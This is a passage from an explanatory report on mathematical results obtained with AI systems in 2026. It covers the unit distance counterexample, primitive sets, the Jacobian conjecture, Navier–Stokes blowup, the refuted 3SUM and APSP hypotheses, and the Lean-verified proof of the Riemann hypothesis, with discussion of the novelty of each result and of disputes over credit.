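The model's version did not give a value for δ. Alon and colleagues, who wanted a short proof, get about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Their value is so small because they chose a k that only just makes B exceed 1, and even that k is nearly 10¹⁸. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) tightens every step and raises δ to 0.014114, about a twenty-fourth of the 1/3 that the upper bound allows.

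### What the nine authors say about novelty

Almost every tool in the proof was already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the argument about classes to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, who used something similar for a question about the classes themselves. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already constructed infinite towers of fields in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the problem needs. Others had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow in a problem about the plane, where there is no obvious reason to use a high-dimensional grid.

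Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people who had thought of number fields could still miss this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one field and take more and more of its points. The prime number theorem for that field then gives the same bound as Erdős's. This is true of every field, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He considered letting the degree increase but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. The model's edited train of thought includes the suggestion that a huge degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

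The nine disagree about how original this was. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same experts had met a month earlier and spent as long looking for a counterexample as they spent on the proof, they would have found one. Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks obvious. Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas" and writes that the proof changes the existing paradigm. He means that it fixes the primes and varies the field, where Erdős did the reverse, which is a much smaller change than a new paradigm in Kuhn's sense. But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

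Gowers suggests measuring such a proof by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample. There were only two options, but this one was surprising because nearly everyone believed Erdős. The second would be to generalise Erdős's grid. The third, which Sawin supplied, would be to let the degree grow while using only small primes. Gowers guesses that the hints are fairly short in total, and shorter than those needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a closely related problem.

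In a sister problem, Erdős asked how few different distances n points can have. Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) recounts that specialists had shown the older techniques could not get past roughly n^(8/9). Guth and Katz invented new techniques that reached n/ln n, up to a constant. Gowers first misheard the OpenAI result as a proof of Erdős's conjecture, which he thought would have needed a major new idea, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a counterexample.

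The result looks like a recombination, degree 2 on the report's scale of novelty. Erdős had already applied number theory to the problem, but not class field towers. The result has so far had limited effect on geometry. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks it shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, though the result supplies no new geometric tools. Sawin tried to extend the method to the distinct distances problem and to unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both.

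Wood also objects that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work. A human who had not read that work could plausibly have reinvented the ideas, but the model had in some sense seen all of it. Victor Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to use their papers for a headline result.

### Primitive sets and a different opening move

Liam Price's solution to Erdős's problem on primitive sets uses less advanced mathematics but has a better claim to be a new method. GPT-5.4 Pro produced it in April. A set is primitive if no member divides another. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members of such a set are large, the sum of 1/(n ln n) over its members n is at most slightly more than 1. Jared Lichtman had lowered the proven bound to about 1.399.

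*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the new argument with a random process. The process starts with a number and repeatedly divides it by prime powers until 1 is left. At each step, the chance of dividing the current number n by q, where q divides n and is a power of a prime p, is ln p/ln n. For n = 12, the chance is ln 2/ln 12 ≈ 0.28 for 2, the same for 4, and ln 3/ln 12 ≈ 0.44 for 3. These probabilities add up to 1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3.

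The process can also run upwards from 1, multiplying by a prime power at each step, with suitably matched probabilities. It then visits a large number n with probability very close to 1/(n ln n). Each number it visits divides the next, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set, and the probabilities of visiting the different members add up to at most 1. If all the members are large, these probabilities are close to the terms 1/(n ln n), so the sum of the terms is at most slightly more than 1.

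Earlier work had implicitly used another process, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. That process favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small. Correcting for this loses a factor of about 1.78, part of which Lichtman had recovered. Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the people who worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

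The rule for the probabilities comes from a formula every number theorist knows: ln n is the sum of ln p over the prime powers q = p^k (k ≥ 1) that divide n. Applying it here was new. Alexeev and colleagues soon used the method to prove another conjecture from 1966 and a revised conjecture of Banks and Martin, and to shorten Lichtman's proof that the primes have the largest total of any primitive set. The entrepreneur and mathematician Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer a separate question of Erdős's. The technique belongs at degree 3, a new method within a framework. Like Erdős's random colouring, it matters mainly because mathematicians can reuse it.

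People did much of the work of making it reusable. Lichtman called the model's raw output "quite poor", and the description in terms of random processes came later. It is unclear how the model found the rule. Contributors on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196* read the published summary of its reasoning, in which the model tries random chains early on, drops them, looks for counterexamples and then returns to random chains. The function that defines the probabilities never appears in the summary. One contributor thought the model had been lucky, since several similar processes do not lead directly to a proof. Another replied that this process works for a clear reason, though luck may have helped the model find it.

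### The Jacobian conjecture

In July an AI system found another counterexample, to a conjecture from 1939. A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that takes (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a map gives the factor by which it stretches small volumes near each point. If that factor is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture was that for any polynomial map of complex numbers with this property, a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere.

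On 19 July Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three variables that violates the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question. They checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle within two days. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A page of algebra is enough to verify this.

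The algebra does not explain where the map comes from. Its polynomials have degree up to 7, so the determinant could have degree 18, and more than 1,300 coefficients have to vanish for it to be constant, while three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao builds on other people's geometric explanations to make the cancellation look less miraculous.

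Tao starts from the multiplication of polynomials. Take a linear polynomial L and a quadratic Q, and map the pair to the cubic LQ. The same cubic can arise in several ways, for instance

x³ − x = x(x² − 1) = (x − 1)(x² + x) = (x + 1)(x² − x).

So the map cannot be undone globally. But it can be undone locally, up to a scaling factor, if L and Q have no root in common. When the cubic changes only slightly, its roots barely move, so one can still tell which root belongs to L. That determines L and Q up to the scaling factor.

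The remaining step is to reduce this map to three variables. L and Q have five coefficients in total, two in L and three in Q. Multiplying L by a nonzero number and dividing Q by the same number leaves their product unchanged. Tao removes this freedom by requiring the resultant of L and Q to equal 1. The resultant is an expression that is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. He then fixes one coefficient of the cubic at 1. The allowed pairs now form a three-dimensional set, and the cubics have three free coefficients. Surprisingly, three coordinates describe the allowed pairs completely, with polynomial formulas for converting pairs to coordinates and back. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

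The ingredients are old, since resultants are invariants of the kind that Gordan's generation studied. Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, shows in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that someone could have found such an example with very elementary mathematics. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, generalises David Speyer's geometric explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, and obtains counterexamples in every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case is still open.

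Disproving the Jacobian conjecture left the field's definitions and methods unchanged but ended part of its research programme. Specialists had proposed stronger statements, partly as ways to prove the conjecture, and these had to be false too. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) gives counterexamples to one of them. ChatGPT found one with four variables after being told that the Jacobian conjecture was false, and Claude then found one with three. As with the World Without End Hypothesis in topology, mathematicians lost an expectation that had guided their work but did not have to give up any theorems.

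### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. The term (u·∇)u, which describes how the flow carries itself along, involves the velocity twice. Such terms can produce infinities in a finite time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square is 1/(1 − t) at time t, which becomes infinite at t = 1. Viscosity counteracts this by smoothing the flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can "blow up" in this way.

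The official problem accepts a blowup under a smooth outside force. If any force were allowed, the question would be trivial, because one could write down a flow that blows up and solve the equation for the force. Usually that force becomes infinite too. The difficulty is to find a flow in which the terms that become infinite cancel well enough to leave a force that stays smooth up to and including the moment of blowup.

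Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked for several years on this approach, known as forcing, but few others had. According to Quanta Magazine, most researchers followed Thomas Hou and Guo Luo's 2013 computer simulation of a fluid in a cylinder and tried to turn such simulations into proofs by controlling every numerical error.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge used AI heavily to pursue the forcing approach. In early September they released proofs that a smooth force can cause blowup in three related systems, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque, reports Tao's view that the method was in principle not far from working for Navier–Stokes. It adds that many specialists had long thought blowup the more likely outcome.

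On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when an external force acts on the fluid. According to The Next Web, about 10,000 agents running at once found it in 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The proof settles the prize problem, and Lean has checked it. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

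Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity…* (November 2026) covers the next step. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, again with heavy AI assistance, that blowup can happen without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations. These are stronger results, since a fluid left entirely to itself can now be shown to reach infinite speed, at least in the equations. (In a real fluid, the equations would stop applying once the motion reached the scale of molecules.)

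Human mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, developed the new method. It was a degree 3 contribution, and the September results extended it to harder equations. Engineers will go on using the Navier–Stokes equations as before, but analysts can no longer hope to prove that solutions always stay smooth.

### Who deserves credit for the forced blowup

Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up forcing after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, the two had their result for the Euler equations on 15 August. On 3 September Buckmaster learned through Alpöge that OpenAI had heard of their progress and was using the same method. He says the word "forced" alarmed him because he knew almost nobody else working that way. Scientific American reports that he also claims OpenAI already had a team on the problem, which turned to forcing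 only after hearing the rumours.

OpenAI denies having seen the work. It says it started on 1 September, the day it heard "rumors of other Millennium Prize resolutions". Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool during the previous two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries.

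The public record does not establish what OpenAI knew. By its own account, it had heard that someone had solved a problem of this kind. That alone is useful, just as knowing that Weil's theorem was true helped the people who simplified his proof. If OpenAI also heard the word "forced", it received, in Gowers's terms, a short and very valuable hint. The agents would still have had to find and prove the extension to Navier–Stokes. The dispute makes it hard to use this result as evidence of how well AI systems choose an approach for themselves.

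Buckmaster also called the AI-written English text of the September results barely readable, and he and Alpöge had begun working through it step by step. On 3 September, in a thread that *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces, Tao had described how a company might use enormous computing power to solve Navier–Stokes internally while hiding its search from the public, and so add almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI announced its proof five days later. Whether Tao's warning applies depends on how much of the proof people come to understand.

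### Two assumptions about the speed of algorithms

In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams released *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP…* (2026), which refutes two assumptions on which computer scientists had based a large body of work. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams says that she and Alman simplified and strengthened the proof.

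The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, −3, 1, 2, 6, 10 does, because −7 + 1 + 6 = 0. A simple method sorts the list, then takes each number a and looks for two others that add up to −a. It starts with the smallest and largest numbers. If their sum is too small, it replaces the smaller one with the next number up, and if the sum is too large, it replaces the larger one with the next number down. This takes about n steps for each a, or n² in total. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0.

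The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places, given the lengths of the direct roads between them. The standard method takes each place k in turn and checks, for every pair, whether going through k shortens the best route found so far, which takes about n³ checks. The corresponding hypothesis was that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(3−ε) steps.

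The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the first saves less than 2% even if its steps are as quick as the simple method's. Nobody is likely to use either algorithm in practice. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small, so both are false.

Computer scientists had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems also have no much faster algorithms. One example is the problem of deciding whether any three of n points lie on a straight line. To solve 3SUM for a list of different numbers, we can turn each number a into the point (a, a³). A line y = mx + c meets the curve y = x³ where x³ − mx − c = 0, and since this equation has no x² term, its three roots add up to zero. Three of the points therefore lie on a line exactly when their numbers add up to zero. An algorithm that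 found such lines in n^(2−ε) steps would also solve 3SUM that quickly, so if the 3SUM hypothesis were true, no such algorithm could exist.

That last sentence is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think the problem about lines is hard. Researchers proved many lower bounds of this form for problems about geometry, networks and text, and those that rest only on one of these two hypotheses no longer have a valid premise. The translations between problems are still valid. If somebody shows, or merely assumes, that 3SUM needs n^1.9 steps, the translation above gives the same bound for lines. Some other problems can now be solved slightly faster too, because the faster algorithm for shortest paths can be used to solve them.

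Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to replacing part of a framework. Researchers knew the two hypotheses might be false, but used them somewhat like axioms in studying which polynomial-time problems are hard. They can no longer use them in their old form. The definitions and translations remain in use, and a weaker hypothesis with a smaller exponent could probably fill much of the same role. That would repair the framework, and most of the old arguments would still work with slightly different numbers.

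### First Proof's second batch

All these results, and the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis, are successes that people chose to announce. Companies seldom publish how often their systems fail. Wood makes this point about the unit distance proof, which gives us no information about the times an AI system wrongly claimed a proof.

The First Proof project gives a fairer sample. Mathematicians from many fields contribute research problems they have solved but whose solutions have never been online. According to Tao, the organisers gave the second batch of ten problems to four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Experts refereed the answers for correctness and exposition, and passed only those that were essentially flawless or needed minor revisions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed. The computing cost was tens to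 hundreds of dollars per problem.

The 70% counts the best of four attempts, so a mathematician who used only one of the systems might have done worse. The sample is also only ten problems, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The contributors had solved every problem themselves, presumably without needing decades or a new theory. The batch therefore measures how well AI systems handle ordinary research questions, and offers little evidence about how well they answer questions nobody has solved or choose which questions to study.

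## November 2026: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from its expected value. The best simple estimate is the logarithmic integral li(x), which adds up the density 1/ln t for all t from 0 to x. For x = 1,000,000 it gives about 78,628, only 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x · ln x/(8π) for every x above 2,657, or about 550 for x = 1,000,000. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI had proved a weaker version.

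### Prime counts and zeros

Riemann linked the primes to the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers s for which ζ(s) = 0. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all of them have real parts between 0 and 1. A zero with real part β adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave's height grows roughly like x^β. If the hypothesis is true, all these zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part is ½, so no wave grows faster than about √x. A single zero with real part 0.9 would add a wave that grows much faster. At x = 10²⁰, √x is 10¹⁰ but x^0.9 is 10¹⁸.

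The functional equation, a formula relating ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s), pairs every nontrivial zero to the left of the critical line with one to the right. A proof therefore only has to exclude zeros on the right.

It also only has to bound the primes from one side. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) cites a theorem of Johnston's that the hypothesis is true exactly when

∫₂ˣ (π(t) − li(t)) dt < 0 for every x > 2,

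where π(t) is the number of primes up to t. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(t) is sometimes larger than li(t), but under the hypothesis these excesses never outweigh the shortfalls before them.

Alpöge also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how the primes are distributed among the possible remainders when divided by a given number. One such function, 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, compares the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave 3.

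### What people expected a proof to need

In July 2024 Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* reported that mathematicians had "no idea how to prove" the hypothesis. Tao, who had forecast in March a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, also suggested that the solution might come from a "collaboration we can't yet imagine" between AI and people. gentic.news' *Terence Tao* dates this remark to 22 March 2026. In October, according to Zador, Tao said on a podcast that the problem was still out of reach for AI and needed something beyond current systems. He thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

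The March forecast has held up fairly well, because the proof seems to depend on a new connection. The October forecast failed within five weeks, although a person and an AI system did make the progress together.

Earlier, in August, Claude had proved in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* that at least two thirds of the nontrivial zeros are simple (not repeated) and lie on the critical line. The previous record was 5/12. The new result still allowed infinitely many zeros off the line. In the introduction, Claude recalls that Riemann called the hypothesis "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very likely) and did not pursue a proof because he did not need one for his immediate purpose. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Ralph Furman and Alpöge took responsibility for communicating the result.

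### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is the claim that there is some fixed number θ below 1 such that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above θ. Until then, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that gets narrower as the imaginary part grows, which gives no fixed θ.

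The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this version. Many arguments need only an error smaller than x by some fixed power. Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

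Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. His description fits a recombination, degree 2 on the scale of novelty. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* and Quanta Magazine trace part of the method to techniques that Dunn and other mathematicians had developed. Number theorists had worked through the proof within two weeks.

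The October release also contained an argument that excludes Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of certain L-functions extremely close to 1. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposed trying the new arguments on an old problem with a known answer. The answer is that exactly nine of the number systems formed by extending the fractions with the square root of a negative number have unique factorisation, and a tenth would have produced a Siegel zero. The aim was to use AI to help people understand the argument.

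### Alpöge's six weeks with Claude

Alpöge saw the argument about Siegel zeros as a version of Stepanov's method with one part missing, the multiplicity (the number of times Stepanov's polynomial vanishes at each solution). Multiplicity comes from derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge therefore looked for something that could stand in for multiplicity. Claude later compiled a timeline of the search:

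- 6 October: They begin with a determinant modelled on Stepanov's polynomial. (A determinant is a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It is zero when one row is a combination of the others.)
- 9 October: They find that the derivatives of a certain theta function are divisible by high powers of some primes.
- From 19 October: They work on a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis for curves, which uses only the sign of one quantity, and look for a counterpart built from automorphic forms.
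- 20 October: They settle on a weighted sum over the primes as the quantity to bound.
- 15 November: The pieces come together late on a Sunday night.

By Alpöge's account, he supplied the analogy with Stepanov, combined two ideas in the simpler setting of curves and guided the work to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. Claude then did most of the technical work near the end, which involved automorphic forms on large groups, a subject Alpöge admits he has not mastered. Claude also suggested the length of the central construction, a chain of about √X steps for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge says this is the line that will most surprise other mathematicians.

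This division of credit rests on the account of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. The account is probably right about the chain, since Alpöge gives up credit for a striking idea. The human contribution was also substantial. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to the summary of the magazine's coverage in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

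### How a one-sided bound excludes zeros

Let Λ(n) be ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* illustrates the argument with the sum

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs up to y and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The last two terms remove the expected size of the sum. For y = 10, the prime powers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute about 9.114, and G(10) = 9.114 − 23.026 + 15.772 ≈ 1.86. The Riemann hypothesis forces G(y) to stay within about 0.046√y of ln 2π ≈ 1.84, apart from small corrections. For y = 10 that allows a difference of about 0.15, and the actual difference is 0.02.

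The Mellin transform of G is the integral of G(y)·y^(−s−1) from 1 to infinity, as a function of s. If G contains a term y^β, the transform contains the integral of y^(β−s−1), which is 1/(s − β) and becomes infinite at s = β. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G, and that wave makes the transform infinite at the zero in the same way.

Suppose somebody proves that G(y) ≤ C·y^θ for all large y, with θ between ½ and 1. This gives no lower bound, so G could still take enormous negative values.

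1. The function C·y^θ − G(y) is never negative for large y.
2. By a theorem of Edmund Landau, if we move s to the left, the transform of such a function first breaks down at a real value of s. A complex s only rotates the contributions to the integral, and they add up to the most when they all point the same way.
3. The zeta function has no real zeros between 0 and 1, so nothing goes wrong on the real axis before s reaches θ.
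4. The transform is therefore finite for every s with real part above θ, and the zeta function has no zeros there.

If the bound holds for every θ above ½, there are no zeros to the right of the critical line and, by the functional equation, no nontrivial zeros to the left.

The proof bounds a sum in which only some of the primes count. In the Gaussian integers some primes, such as 5, split into two factors, while others, such as 3 and 7, do not and are called inert. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) uses other number systems of this kind and gives each inert prime a weight of 2 and each split prime a weight of 0. This brings in a second L-function, whose zeros could cancel the infinities caused by the zeros of the first. The proof therefore needs a number system whose second L-function has no zeros in the relevant region. *The Riemann Hypothesis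 for humans* (Holtz, 2026) uses a quadratic large sieve, a standard tool for showing that most functions in a family behave well, to find one. It also shows that it is enough to check the weighted sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on.

### How theta lifts supply the bound

Chebyshev's work on factorials in the 1850s contains a simple version of the next idea. A whole number divisible by 2⁸, 3⁴, 5² and 7 is either zero or at least 2⁸ × 3⁴ × 5² × 7 = 3,628,800, which is 10!. So if a nonzero whole number is fairly small and divisible by high powers of many primes, taking logarithms gives an upper bound on a weighted sum over those primes.

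Theta functions supply numbers of this kind. The simplest one is

θ(t) = 1 + 2e^(−πt) + 2e^(−4πt) + 2e^(−9πt) + …,

which satisfies θ(1/t) = √t · θ(t). For t = 2, for example, θ(2) ≈ 1.0037 and θ(½) ≈ 1.4195, which is √2 times as large. Riemann used this symmetry to derive the functional equation. Alpöge and Claude took theta functions on elliptic curves with extra symmetries, such as those of the Gaussian integers. After division by a suitable constant, the a-th derivative at zero is divisible by p to a power of about a/p + a/p³ + a/p⁵ + … for each inert prime p. For a = 1,000 and p = 7, that is roughly the 146th power, less a small correction. Only odd powers of p appear, just as in the weighted prime sum.

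A single construction of this type gives a bound with too large an error. To reduce the error, the proof repeats an operation called a theta lift. An automorphic form is a function with a very large group of symmetries, like the modular forms in Wiles's proof. Some theta functions have two sets of variables and are symmetric in each. If we multiply one of these by an automorphic form in the first set and integrate over that set, we get an automorphic form in the second set. This is the theta lift, and it can be the input for the next lift. Each lift adds to the divisibility by inert primes, so a chain of lifts takes the place of multiplicity.

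Liu's version compares two estimates of the same determinant.

1. Choose a length m of about √x for the chain. (Liu takes the first power of 2 that is at least √x, so x = 1,000,000 would give 1,024.)
2. Construct many automorphic forms and treat their lifts as vectors. Because of the divisibility, one can divide them by large products of primes. This makes the vectors shorter but keeps their coordinates integral, up to a small error.
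3. Bound the volume of the box that the vectors span. Hadamard's inequality says that it is at most the product of their lengths. In logarithms, and averaged over the vectors, this gives an upper estimate of about A − mR + E, where R is the weighted prime sum minus its expected value, A is a main term and E is an error.
4. Find a lower estimate of the same volume. A nonzero number with integral coordinates cannot be too small in every sense at once, and this leads to a bound of about A − E.
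5. Combine the two estimates. From A − E ≤ A − mR + E we get mR ≤ 2E.

The main term A is much larger than the errors, but it cancels. After rescaling, the error grows more slowly than any fixed power of x. Dividing by m ≈ √x gives an upper bound on R of about x^(−½+δ) for any small δ > 0. Liu's R corresponds to G(x)/x, so this is the one-sided bound required for the analytic argument.

The calculation also shows why the length √x makes sense. A chain of length x^0.3 would exclude only zeros with real part above 0.7. A chain longer than √x by a fixed power of x, with equally small errors, is impossible because it would exclude zeros from the critical line itself, where Hardy proved in 1914 that there are infinitely many.

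Most of the work goes into step 4, because the proof has to control how divisible the determinant is by each prime. Liu does this by comparing the determinant with altered versions of itself, choosing a suitable alteration for each prime.

### Published theories and new steps

Liu's proof cites only published results and does not rely on the Lean code. Its ingredients come from across more than a century:

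| Theory | Origin | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hadamard's inequality | 1893 | Bounds the volume from above |
| Landau's theorem | 1905 | Turns a one-sided bound into a region without zeros |
| Selmer groups, which measure solutions that pass tests at every prime | 1950s | Limit unwanted divisibility in the determinant |
| The Siegel–Weil formula and related work on theta functions | 1930s to 1960s | Lets one calculate averages of theta functions and compare chains of lifts |
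| Galois representations attached to automorphic forms | From about 1970 | Turn questions about the forms into questions about matrices |
| Fontaine's period rings | From about 1980 | Control those matrices at the most difficult primes |

The fifth row covers the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures connecting automorphic forms with the symmetries of algebraic numbers. On the day of the release, Tao wrote that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on this program and on arithmetic geometry. Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta Magazine, thought it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

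Alpöge regards the sign-based proof for curves as new in its own right, but he sketches it in only a few lines, so it is hard to judge. He says the other new steps are the determinant built directly from automorphic forms and the chain of lifts that replaces multiplicity. Once one lift had given a multiplicity of 2, he expected more lifts to give higher multiplicities. Theta lifts were decades old, and number theorists had often used several in succession, but not this many or for this purpose.

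### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released the proof only as code. He and Claude generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he thought it would be inappropriate to publish it. His accompanying note gave an outline that experts could not follow. One told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) puts the archive at 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, and notes that the proof was certified before anyone had written out the argument for human readers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The checkers worked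 from an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so malicious instructions in the archive could not have affected them. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend.

Almost immediately, in a manuscript dated 20 November, J. L. Nielsen argued that the proof was invalid because some of its intermediate definitions are trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responds with an independent build and a dependency analysis. The objection also fails on general grounds, because a trivially true condition may be useless but cannot make a valid deduction invalid. The final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

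### From the code to a written proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. A more readable edition has about 300,000, so line counts depend a good deal on presentation. Rubinstein's group found that six checkers accepted the compact edition. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) traces individual declarations through three versions of the code and quotes Sernau calling the new one "a rewriting". Alpöge had predicted in his announcement that people would simplify the proof, probably at once.

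The written accounts improved almost as quickly. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to produce a guide, which grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. The longer version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright. Around the end of the month, Liu completed a proof of nearly 700 pages based on Sernau's arrangement, with GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 helping to draft, reason and check.

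A written proof and a Lean proof can differ in detail. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof has settled that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians still have to check Liu's text in the ordinary way if they want to learn from it.

Holtz's paper of 2 December is much shorter because it concentrates on the analytic half of the argument. It reformulates the arithmetic bound on a single space but does not derive it. People are evidently eager for explanations. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne lecture on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

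### Zador's map of five proofs

Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges over mathematics. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and used Claude to help assign each Lean file to a field, based on the file's name and the names of its results. He did this for the Riemann proof, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three theorems that people had proved: Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao proved in 2023.

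The Riemann proof ranked first on both of his measures. Its steps cover an "effective" number of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps, where one step uses another, join different fields. The effective number is lower when the steps are unevenly spread, so a proof with half its steps in one field and a quarter in each of two others would score between 2 and 3.

These figures are weak evidence that the proof is a recombination. File names are a crude guide to content, and Zador sorted the files for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes more roughly than the others. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* classifies the same archive by the identifiers in each file, but its labels match a language model's reading only about half the time. Longer proofs can also include more detours, so the shorter versions might score differently. Five proofs, two of them by AI, are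 too few to show that AI proofs in general are broader.

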